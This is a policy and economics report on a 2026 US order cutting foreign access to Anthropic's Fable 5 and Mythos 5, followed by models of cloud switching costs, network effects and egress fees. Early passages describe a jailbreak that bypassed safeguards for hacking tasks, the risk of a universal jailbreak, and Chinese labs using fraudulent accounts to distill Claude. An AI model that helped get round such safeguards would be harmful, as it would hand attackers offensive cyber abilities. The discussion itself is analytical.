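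In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

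It is hard to say how much the shutdown contributed to Anthropic's commitments. The company had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. An executive order of June 2 had also created a voluntary scheme under which the government could see advanced models up to 30 days before release, but it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. After June 12, Anthropic and its competitors knew that the government might shut down a model even without a licensing requirement, so they had more reason to volunteer.

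The clearest change was a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic can apply it without knowing anyone's nationality because it acts on the content of requests. If Amazon's report was the government's only concern, a classifier like this would have dealt with it far more precisely than a ban on foreigners.

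Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for this and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The government can therefore repeat the threat whenever it wants something more, and Anthropic can't be sure what would count as a breach.

### Security risk or punishment

Lutnick didn't explain his reasons in the letter of June 12. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". According to Axios, the administration's position was that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning.

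Anthropic called the order "a misunderstanding" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

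Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. But Anthropic named the models, so others could repeat the comparison, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reports that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If these accounts are right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have done the same with Kimi.

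The government could answer that the danger was what a future jailbreak might allow. A narrow jailbreak bypasses the safeguards for one kind of task, while a universal one would give anyone with a Fable 5 account most of the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but that someone probably would eventually. So the two sides may have disagreed less about Amazon's finding than about how much risk to accept in a model whose safeguards will probably fail one day. Anthropic argues that a standard strict enough to stop Fable 5 would stop nearly all new models from leading developers.

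Others suspected the government was punishing Anthropic. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using its models in government work. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him and a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

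Some of the evidence supports the critics. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's measures. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that they were unlawful retaliation against a government critic, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security when it excluded Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.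 Neither case was about the June order.

Events during the shutdown suggest that hostility toward Anthropic wasn't the whole reason for the order, though it may explain why officials issued such a harsh one so quickly. The warning came from a company with money invested in Anthropic. Anthropic also wasn't the only developer under pressure, since the government asked OpenAI to limit its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI did so. The government lifted the order in less than three weeks.

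### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company privately that it needs a license for something it could previously do without one. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The order to Anthropic was much broader, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls its scope unprecedented.

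Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the export bureau require a license when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees the models' reported hacking abilities as a factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in the world, which here included Canadians and Britons.

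Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an American engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats it as a "deemed export" to China. A deemed export requires a *release*, which means the technology is revealed to the colleague. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets only an answer and never sees the model's weights, design or code.

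Commerce's earlier statements support this objection. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In a 2016 rule, it wrote that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act only months before the letter, to give the bureau power over remote use.

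Rozenshtein, who finds the government's legal framework plausible, considers what the order might control. The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the suppliers' servers, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce could also try to control the model's answers. Instructions for building a cyberweapon may be technology under the regulations, so giving them to a foreigner might be an export. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous ones.

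The third possibility is that any use of the model counts as an export. Commerce might defend this by pointing to distillation, the practice of training a new model on another model's answers. Someone who collects enough answers can copy some of what the model can do, so using it might reveal the technology. The Harvard essay responds that it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly than software sold in a form that only computers can read. A skilled buyer can work back from that form to something like the original code, yet the export rules don't treat showing such software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

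No court has decided the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, D.C. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion probably exaggerated the harm, since it had used Fable 5 for three days at most and its competitors had lost it too, but it had a legitimate complaint about losing a product it had paid for and built into its work.

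Legion voluntarily dropped its suit soon after access returned, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic had not joined the suit. It was negotiating with the same officials and had more to gain from a quick settlement than from a ruling. Any developer in its position would face the same choice, so the government may be able to use this power again without having to defend it in court.

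Commerce later gave up one alternative when the November 2026 rule repealed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, which had created a control category for closed models' weights. The category wouldn't have covered people who only send requests to a model, but it would have given Commerce a published rule with technical criteria that applied to every developer. Commerce now has to rely on letters to individual companies or write a new rule. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that the regulations reserve for new technologies.

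The November rule also does not classify remote use as an export. If Commerce had been confident in the theory behind its June letter, it could have applied that theory to rented chips.

### Bars that developers set themselves

Model developers had been refusing foreign customers on their own initiative for years. OpenAI never offered its services in China, but programmers there reached its API through servers abroad. In June 2024 OpenAI told API users that from July 9 it would block traffic from countries it didn't support. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its service had not changed and eligible Chinese customers could still use the models in its data centers outside China.

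Anthropic didn't serve China, but a Chinese company could sign up through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries it doesn't serve, wherever the customer operates. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate gives some idea of how much business Anthropic turned away from customers who were open about their identity, but not of how many came back under other names.

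In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they used to train their own models. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary customers. Some of the activity may have predated the ownership rule, and Anthropic could count only the accounts it had detected.

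An ownership test also misses companies that have close ties to China but are owned by others. In June 2026 American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. They reportedly meant a South Korean telecommunications provider, which might well pass a 50% ownership test.

These restrictions affected far fewer people than the June shutdown because they applied to places and companies. A Chinese engineer at a London bank, for example, could keep using Claude through the bank. The restrictions also left gaps, which the shutdown avoided only by cutting off every American user as well. Anthropic could tolerate that for 18 days partly because the models were new.

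Anthropic could obey a similar order more precisely only if it knew the nationality of each person behind each account. Its business customers would have to check their own staff and users too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, these checks would mean collecting identity documents on a far larger scale than researchers have proposed for cloud companies. Those proposals would cover only a handful of very large customers.

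## How switching costs and network effects hold a customer

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, most of its customers could send their next request to another model, but a business whose records and software are in one company's cloud might need months to leave. Economists began studying this kind of dependence in earnest in the 1980s, mostly to explain prices. Their models also help work out how much a supplier can demand before a customer leaves.

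A switching cost is what a customer must spend or lose to move from one supplier to another. Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) traces it to investments, such as equipment or staff training, that are useful only with the current supplier and that the customer would have to make again with a new one. Equipment binds a customer less as it ages, because it loses value until the customer has to replace it anyway. Training and stored data bind the customer more over time, because staff learn more of the supplier's tools and files accumulate.

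### A cheap first price and an expensive second one

The basic model has two identical suppliers and one customer, who buys one unit of a service in each of two periods. Each unit costs either supplier 100 to provide, and switching suppliers costs the customer 30. Neither supplier can commit in the first period to a price for the second. The customer would pay more than 130 rather than go without.

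It is easiest to start with the second period. The rival can offer the service for as little as 100, but the customer would also have to pay 30 to move, which makes 130 in total. The current supplier therefore keeps the customer by charging just under 130, and earns 30. In the first period both suppliers know that whoever wins the customer will earn that 30 later, so each is willing to lose up to 30 to win it. Competition pushes the first price down to

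100 − 30 = 70

Over the two periods the customer pays 70 + 130 = 200, the same as it would without a switching cost. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, likewise found that the prospect of later profits makes suppliers compete hard for market share when a market is new. Banks compete this way when they offer gifts for opening an account.

The customer's total bill is unchanged, but by the second period it has already spent the discount and must either pay 130 or go through a costly move. A start-up that gets a year of free machines from a cloud company and builds its software on the company's own tools ends up in the same position.

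The discount also compensates the customer for only part of what it gives up. Suppliers competing for a new customer pass on in advance the profit they expect to make once it is locked in. But the discount doesn't compensate the customer if a government later uses the customer's dependence to impose a condition, because the government wasn't bidding for the customer's business in the first period.

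### Time, newcomers and limits on discounts

The basic model has no discounting, so money next year is worth as much as money now. If suppliers value next year's money 10% less, the later profit of 30 is worth only 27 to them today, and the first price rises to 73. A supplier short of cash will value later profit even less. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of American supermarkets in which the chains under the most financial strain raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions.

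The basic model also has no new customers in the second period. Suppose instead that newcomers arrive in every period, that each customer has an 80% chance of staying in the market for another period, and that suppliers still value later money 10% less. Farrell and Klemperer show that if new suppliers can enter freely, newcomers pay

100 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 30) = 78.40

and existing customers pay 30 more, or 108.40. Existing customers pay less than 130 because they can now move to a supplier that is selling to newcomers at 78.40. The supplier loses 21.60 on each newcomer and earns back 8.40 in every later period that the customer remains.

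| | Price for a new customer | Price for an existing customer |
|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 100 | 100 |
| Basic model | 70 | 130 |
| Later money worth 10% less | 73 | 130 |
| The same, with newcomers in every period | 78.40 | 108.40 |

The markup shrinks further when customers pay often. *Switching Costs* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) gives the example of an internet provider that bills monthly. If customers never leave the market and money loses 1% of its value each month, Farrell and Klemperer's formula puts the monthly price for existing customers at 100.30. An extra 0.30 a month, forever, is worth 30 today. The switching cost therefore limits the total a supplier can extract over the whole relationship. The Tuck School of Business's *Lock In* gives the example of a telephone customer who would pay $100 to change carriers. The current carrier can raise its prices until the future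 premiums are worth a total of about $99 today.

These results depend on suppliers being able to offer newcomers a better deal. A supplier that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between profiting from its existing customers and attracting new ones. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, studied two such suppliers in a market where new customers keep arriving and some old ones leave. They found that prices and profits were higher than without switching costs. The larger supplier has more locked-in customers to profit from, so it usually charges more and loses market share to the smaller one.

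Discounts also have a floor, because a supplier that pays people to sign up will attract people who take the money and never buy again. The supplier may instead spend its expected profit on advertising, in which case customers pay the high later price without having received an early discount. A contract that fixes future prices helps only partly, because the supplier can still let quality decline.

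Economists disagree about whether switching costs raise prices overall. Most models suggest that they do, but switching costs can lower prices if suppliers fix a price forever and customers know it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) reported little convincing evidence from real markets, although the few laboratory experiments suggested that switching costs raise profits.

### When leaving is costly because others stay

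A customer can decide on its own whether to pay a switching cost. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it, so what a customer loses by leaving depends on what others do.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three ways a product can become more useful as more people use it. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A computer that many people own attracts more software. A popular make of car is easier to repair because more mechanics know it. Nvidia benefits from the second effect, since programmers write tools for the chips that most AI developers use. A popular cloud benefits from something like the third, because more engineers know how to run it. Hosted models have weaker network effects. A law firm that uses Claude to summarize contracts gains little when another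 law firm does the same, apart from any tools that other companies build around the model.

Suppose 100 companies all use platform A. To each company, A is worth 50 plus 1 for every company on it, counting that company too. Platform B is worth 70 plus 1 for every company on it, and moving is free. Each company now gets 150 and would get 170 if they all moved to B, but the first company to move alone would get only 71.

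| Companies already on B | Value of staying on A | Value of moving to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 71 |
| 20 | 130 | 91 |
| 39 | 111 | 110 |
| 40 | 110 | 111 |
| 99 | 51 | 170 |

All 100 companies would prefer to be on B together, but none will go first. If 40 moved, the other 60 would want to follow, and each move would make the next more attractive until all 100 were on B. Economists call this tipping. If too few moved, the market would return to A.

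In Katz and Shapiro's model, customers decide how much to pay for a product based on how large they expect its network to become. If they expect one supplier to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does come to dominate. The same products and costs can therefore lead to one surviving supplier or to several, depending on what customers expect.

### How early choices can settle a market

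Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled users who choose one after another between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In a simple version, half of the users prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each user gets a value of 10 from the technology they prefer or 6 from the other, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. Once A is five adopters ahead, even users who prefer B choose A, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. Everyone who arrives later therefore chooses A too.

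A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like winnings in a coin-tossing game. One technology eventually gets five ahead, after 25 arrivals on average, and chance determines which one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, which works through the model, uses the mathematics of the "gambler's ruin", the problem of when a gambler who keeps betting will run out of money. If technologies instead became less attractive as more people used them, no lead would become permanent.

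Arthur concluded that a market can become locked in to an inferior technology, that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand isn't enough to predict which technology will win, and that standard taxes or subsidies will not easily undo the result. In his model, users care only about those who chose before them. Farrell and Klemperer point out that an early lead may be even more powerful if users also expect others to follow the leader.

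The economists Liebowitz and Margolis disagree, arguing that ownership and contracts can solve many of these problems because the owner of a better network can profit by getting people to move to it. The example of the 100 companies partly supports them. The first company to move loses 79, the second loses 77, and so on, so B's owner could persuade the first 40 to move by paying them 1,600 in total. Once everyone had moved, it could recover the money by charging each company 16, and they would all still be better off than on A.

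B needs an owner that has enough money to make these payments and knows how much each company needs. An open technology that nobody owns has no one to pay the companies. A supplier could also promise a very low price to anyone who joins a network that then fails to grow, but Farrell and Klemperer find that such contracts are rare. Customers may doubt that a young company could afford to honor the promise.

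A large customer can sometimes start the move by itself. If one company accounted for 40 of the 100 users in the example, it would at first lose by moving, getting 110 on B instead of 150 on A. The other users would then follow, and it would get 170.

### The largest demand a customer will accept

A supplier can use its hold on a customer to charge more, or to make the customer accept a condition such as reporting its large training runs. Either way, the largest demand the customer will accept is

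*D* = *s* + *q*

Here *s* is the switching cost, and *q* is the value of the quality the customer would lose by switching, net of any difference in price. If the rival is better, *q* is negative. In the basic model the suppliers are identical, so *q* is zero and *D* is 30, the markup in the second period. If the customer would switch rather than go without the service, and has time to switch, *D* is also the *L* in the earlier rule that a customer complies when *C* < *L*.

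*q* includes network effects. In the example of the 100 companies, A is worse than B by 20, but a company that switched alone would lose the benefit of 99 other users. So *q* is 99 − 20 = 79, and A's supplier could demand up to 79 from every company even though they would all prefer B. If the companies could agree to move together, *q* would be −20 and A's supplier could demand nothing.

Price increases and other conditions use up the same *D*. If a supplier already charges 130 in the basic model, the customer will leave over a condition that costs the customer as little as 1. If the supplier charges 110, the customer will accept a condition that costs up to 20. If a government wants to impose rules through a cloud company, the company's own prices may therefore have already used up much of the leverage.

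A lasting condition also costs more than a one-time demand. The start-up from the first section, which could move to a rival cloud for $1 million, would accept a single report that costs $200,000. If the report were due every year, five years of reports would cost as much as moving, ignoring discounting, so the start-up would leave if it expected to need compute for longer than that.

Only suppliers that don't make the same demand count as alternatives. Suppose a government ordered every cloud company the start-up would normally consider to require the reports, and the only remaining supplier had older chips that would slow the start-up's work, at a cost of $4 million. Moving would still cost $1 million, so *D* would rise to $5 million.

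A rival can reduce *D* by paying for the move. If switching costs the customer $50 and setting up the account costs the new supplier $25, the new supplier can cover both as long as it expects to earn more than $75 from the customer. American telephone companies have paid customers to switch.

Switching costs differ between customers, and suppliers rarely know what each customer's are. In a model by the economist Chen that Farrell and Klemperer describe, a supplier sets one price for all its existing customers, and those with low switching costs leave. A condition that applies to everyone would likewise bind the customers who find it hardest to move and drive away those who can move easily.

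Researchers can estimate switching costs from people's choices. Farrell and Klemperer report estimates of about 4% of the value of a loan for Norwegian bank customers and $3.43 for households changing breakfast cereals, which is more than the price of any of the cereals. The cereal estimate is probably that high because switching costs are hard to separate from taste. Evidence from computing is more relevant. After accounting for other reasons to prefer a supplier, one researcher still found that American federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from the company that had already supplied them.

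### What a sudden cut-off adds

When a supplier raises its price, the customer can keep using the service while it prepares to leave. A customer that is suddenly cut off has to do without the service until it has finished moving. Let *d* be what it loses each day without the service, *T* the number of days the move takes, and *n* the days of notice it gets. If the notice is shorter than the move, losing the service costs

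*L* = *s* + *q* + *d* × (*T* − *n*)

Suppose the start-up needs 60 days to move and loses $50,000 each day its product is offline. The rival cloud is just as good, so *q* is zero.

| Notice | Loss while offline | Total cost of losing the service |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $4 million |
| 50 days | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 60 days or more | None | $1 million |

A supplier that can cut off the start-up without notice can therefore demand four times as much as one that must give two months' notice. Each day of notice in the contract is worth $50,000 to the start-up, up to the number of days it needs to move to another supplier.

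The time a move takes, *T*, depends partly on what the supplier holds. If the supplier has the only copy of the customer's data, as Microsoft had of Nayara Energy's old email, *T* lasts until the supplier hands the data over, and the customer may never get it back. If a business uses a hosted model and has already tested a substitute, *T* may be a few minutes, and a sudden cut-off does almost no extra harm.

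### When lock-in fails

Lock-in is weak when customers already use several suppliers at once, a practice economists call multi-homing. A business that runs the same work on two clouds has already done most of the work of switching. If the second cloud can take on the full workload, a cut-off by the first causes little interruption. A rarely used account on a second cloud offers much less protection, because the business's software may not run there and machines may not be available when needed.

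Multi-homing also weakens network effects. Many households bought DVD players but kept their video recorders, so they could try the new format without giving up the old one. In the example of the 100 companies, a company that could afford both platforms would keep the benefit of A's users while it waited for others to join B. Suppliers can prevent this with contracts that forbid customers from using a rival.

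Common interfaces remove much of the switching cost, because software written for one supplier also works with another. They also merge the suppliers' networks. If one supplier has 70 users and another has 30, a common interface gives customers of both a network of 100, so the larger supplier loses its advantage. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while companies with small networks tend to favor it. Gillette repeatedly changed its razor design so that other companies' blades would not fit, according to Klemperer.

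If the leading supplier refuses to cooperate, other companies may build converters, which let software or equipment made for one supplier work with another. Huawei's attempt to run CUDA on other chips is an example. A converter lowers *s*, but if programs run more slowly through it, the customer gives up some quality and *q* rises. Suppliers can sometimes use patents or copyright to block converters.

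A fast-growing market brings in customers with no ties to any supplier, and a new company can win them without persuading anyone to switch. Growth also means that the first users of a new network wait less time for it to become large. In the cloud market, about 35% of spending in the third quarter of 2026 was new compared with a year earlier, although some of it came from existing customers. Growth does less for customers who are already locked in, because a company with ten years of records in one cloud faces the same switching cost however many newcomers choose another.

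A customer that foresees lock-in can't always avoid it. In the basic model, both suppliers offer prices of 70 now and 130 later, so the customer gains nothing by knowing what will happen. Foresight can even weaken competition, because customers respond less to a low first price if they realize that a supplier with a larger market share will charge more later (Klemperer 1987, *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*).

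Foreseeing lock-in helps customers who can act on it, usually large ones. They can ask for fixed prices and long notice periods, or require a supplier to license its product to a second company that they could switch to. In the late 1970s, American federal agencies used their buying power to make mainframe suppliers' systems compatible with rival systems. A customer can also decide in advance to ignore switching costs when it next chooses a supplier, so that its current one has to compete on price, but it will then sometimes pay for an unnecessary move.

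Smaller customers can keep copies of their data elsewhere and pay for a standby service. If the start-up puts the chance of a sudden cut-off at one in ten, its expected loss from being offline is $300,000, so a standby that could take over immediately would be worth up to that much.

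## What it costs to leave a cloud provider

The earlier examples assumed that the start-up could change clouds for $1 million, a round number that keeps the arithmetic simple. The real cost has several parts, and a rule that removes one of them may barely change the total. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has measured some of these parts, and the European Union has begun to limit them by law.

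### What a customer has to pay for or redo

Cloud companies let customers bring data in for free but charge an egress fee for each gigabyte they take out, at a rate that falls with volume. According to Microsoft's *Bandwidth pricing*, the first 100 gigabytes leaving Europe or North America each month are free, and the price then falls in steps from $0.087 to $0.05 per gigabyte.

Software is harder to move than data. A program that needs only a rented machine with a standard operating system will run almost anywhere. But a company that analyzes its sales in BigQuery, Google's analytics service, has to export the tables, rewrite its queries for another product and check that the answers still match. Companies can avoid this by using only tools that every cloud supports, but some customers told researchers they would then miss the newest features.

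When a company switches providers, it has to train its staff on the new provider's tools or hire people who already know them. In Jigsaw's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research* (2024), a set of 60 interviews for the CMA, customers complained of a major skills gap in their own teams and a difficult hiring market. They also worried that a move would take engineers away from the rest of the business.

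Many large customers promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. Suppose a company gets 10% off for spending $1.2 million a year at list prices, so it pays $1.08 million. If it moved a third of its work to a rival, it would lose the discount and pay $800,000 for the rest. The rival would have to do for $280,000 what now costs $360,000 just to keep the company's total bill the same. In its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report*, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, worried that such discounts push customers toward a single provider. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later concluded that rivals could match the discounts and still make a profit, so the discounts did not harm competition in their current form.

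License terms matter when one company sells both the cloud and the software that runs on it. Microsoft sells Windows Server and the SQL Server database to customers of every big cloud, but customers who already own licenses often can't use them on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

A company that rents AI chips faces a different mix of costs. Moving the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would cost about $165 at Microsoft's list price, and some customers told Jigsaw that they rent computing power from smaller providers as a "commodity". The difficulty is finding another provider with enough equivalent chips available. If the start-up from the earlier examples lost its access and its product went offline, each month of waiting for chips would cost it $1.5 million.

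### Moving a petabyte and its applications

Suppose a European company keeps one petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, on Microsoft's cloud Azure, pays $100,000 a month for all its cloud services, and wants to move to Amazon's cloud, AWS. Microsoft publishes prices for up to about 500 terabytes a month, so the company spreads the transfer over two months. With prices per terabyte, and the first tenth of a terabyte free, each month's fee is

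(10 × $87) + (40 × $83) + (100 × $70) + (349.9 × $50) = $28,685

Moving a petabyte out of Azure costs about $57,000, or $47,000 if the data travels mostly over other companies' networks rather than Microsoft's. Microsoft waives this fee for customers leaving Azure. The transfer would take a little over nine days on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

The other costs have no price list, so this estimate assumes that ten engineers spend six months rewriting and testing the applications and learning the new tools, at $15,000 a month each. It also assumes that the company pays its old bill for three extra months, because Jigsaw found that companies typically ran both services side by side before switching the old one off.

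Finally, its main database runs on Microsoft's SQL Server and needs 16 virtual processors, the units in which clouds rent out processing power. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* implies a charge of $0.421 per virtual processor per hour for Windows with the Enterprise edition of SQL Server, or about $3,700 a year each. The company pays this for three years because it can't use the licenses it already owns.

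| Cost | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | $900,000 | 63% |
| Running both clouds for three months | $300,000 | 21% |
| Database licenses for three years | $177,000 | 12% |
| Egress fees, if Microsoft charged them | $57,000 | 4% |
| Total | $1,434,000 | |

Engineers' time is the largest cost, and would be even if the work took half as long. But a company that only stores an archive has few applications to rewrite, so egress fees could be most of its cost. A company whose databases need more than 81 virtual processors would pay more for three years of licenses than for the ten engineers. A company that left six months before the end of a commitment to spend $100,000 a month might owe another $600,000, but it could avoid that by waiting until the commitment ended.

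AI may reduce the largest cost, which is engineering work. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), coding agents should reduce the engineering effort of switching "at least to a degree". If they did 90% of the engineers' work in the example, the engineering cost would fall to $90,000. Paying for two clouds during the move would then be the largest expense, unless the agents also shortened that period.

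Jigsaw's interviews with cloud customers support the idea that labor matters most. When asked what would make switching hard, customers rarely thought of egress fees first and more often cited technical problems. A start-up could switch in a few weeks, while an established company might need months or years. Those who had switched usually found it harder and slower than they had expected. The sample was small, and most interviewees had never switched, so they were partly guessing.

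### How few customers switch

On July 31, 2025, the CMA concluded an investigation by finding that competition in cloud services was not working well. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year, according to its *Summary of final decision* (2025). The CMA's *Appendix H* describes how it measured this. AWS, Microsoft and Google provided lists of customers that spent more than $1,000 a year. The CMA looked for customers whose spending with one provider had fallen by at least 85% from one year to the next, then searched for the same names on the other two lists. It counted a customer as having switched if its spending elsewhere had risen by at least 60% of the drop. For example, a company that cut its annual Microsoft spending from $10,000 to $1,000 would count if its AWS spending rose by at least $5,400.

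In 2022, 41 of 47,031 customers (0.09%) switched providers, and the rates for 2020 and 2021 were about the same. The three companies lost at most 0.13% of their revenue to switching in any of those years.

The count depends heavily on the method. In the provisional version of *Appendix H*, from January 2025, the CMA counted 430 customers that switched in 2022, ten times as many as in the final version, although the total number of customers was similar. Both versions miss customers that moved to or from smaller providers, and any that took more than a year to move. The CMA advises readers to rely on the general magnitude. Even the higher figure is below 1% of customers, and the CMA noticed that switching was especially rare among large customers, who have the most complex systems.

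A low switching rate doesn't prove that leaving is expensive. Most of the people Jigsaw interviewed saw no strong reason to move, and some customers told the CMA they were satisfied. In the two-period model, nobody switches, however small the switching cost. A better sign of market power is that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA estimated that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

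### Egress fees and Microsoft's licenses

The CMA couldn't measure the burden of egress fees from what customers paid, because a customer that stays put to avoid a fee pays nothing. So the CMA's *Appendix M* multiplies the amount of data each British customer stored by the list price for moving it out of London. On average, moving everything once would cost between nothing and 10% of a year's cloud spending, depending on the provider. The $57,000 in the example is within that range, at 4.8% of a year's bill. The smallest customers of AWS and Microsoft would pay the largest share of their yearly spending.

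AWS and Microsoft replied that many customers get discounts and that they had already made switching free. Microsoft added that the average would be lower if larger customers were given more weight. Oracle, a smaller rival, objected that a percentage understates the shock of a $10 million bill. The CMA kept its method and called egress fees a key commercial barrier to switching or using several clouds.

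The evidence that egress fees matter is stronger for customers that use several clouds than for those that leave. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, one customer said that egress fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill and that the main burden of switching was time and effort. Another said that running two connected clouds cost it ten times as much in egress fees as leaving would. A customer that copies 10 terabytes a day from Azure to another cloud would pay about $224,000 a year at list prices, four times what it would pay to move a petabyte out once.

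The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its software than it charged its own cloud customers. AWS and Google passed on at least some of that cost, and customers generally saw them as more expensive. Microsoft also withheld some products from its rivals' clouds. Customers used certain Microsoft products far more on Azure than on AWS or Google, and the CMA attributed at least part of the difference to Microsoft's licensing terms.

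The group that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary commitments instead (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation*). Both companies promised British customers 180 days of free egress when they switch, even if they move only one service, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for data that customers send between clouds they use at the same time, to write these terms into contracts, and to connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's.

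Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) presents its changes to egress, switching and compatibility as a response to the issues the CMA had raised, but the CMA saw no material progress on licensing. That was one reason its board decided to open an investigation of Microsoft's business software, planned for May 2026, which could lead to binding rules on licenses. The board also planned to review the cloud commitments after six months.

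In the example, free egress would save the company $57,000, while a rule letting it bring its licenses to AWS would save $177,000. The voluntary commitments therefore removed the smallest of the four costs and barely changed the other three.

### European rules on switching

The EU's Data Act, whose main provisions have applied since September 2025, goes further than the British commitments because it is law and covers many more providers. Providers can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running in the meantime. Afterward the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

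The Act also limits switching charges to the provider's own costs, and bans these charges altogether from January 12, 2027, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*. Providers may still charge at cost for data that a customer regularly sends between two clouds. The ban doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed contract early.

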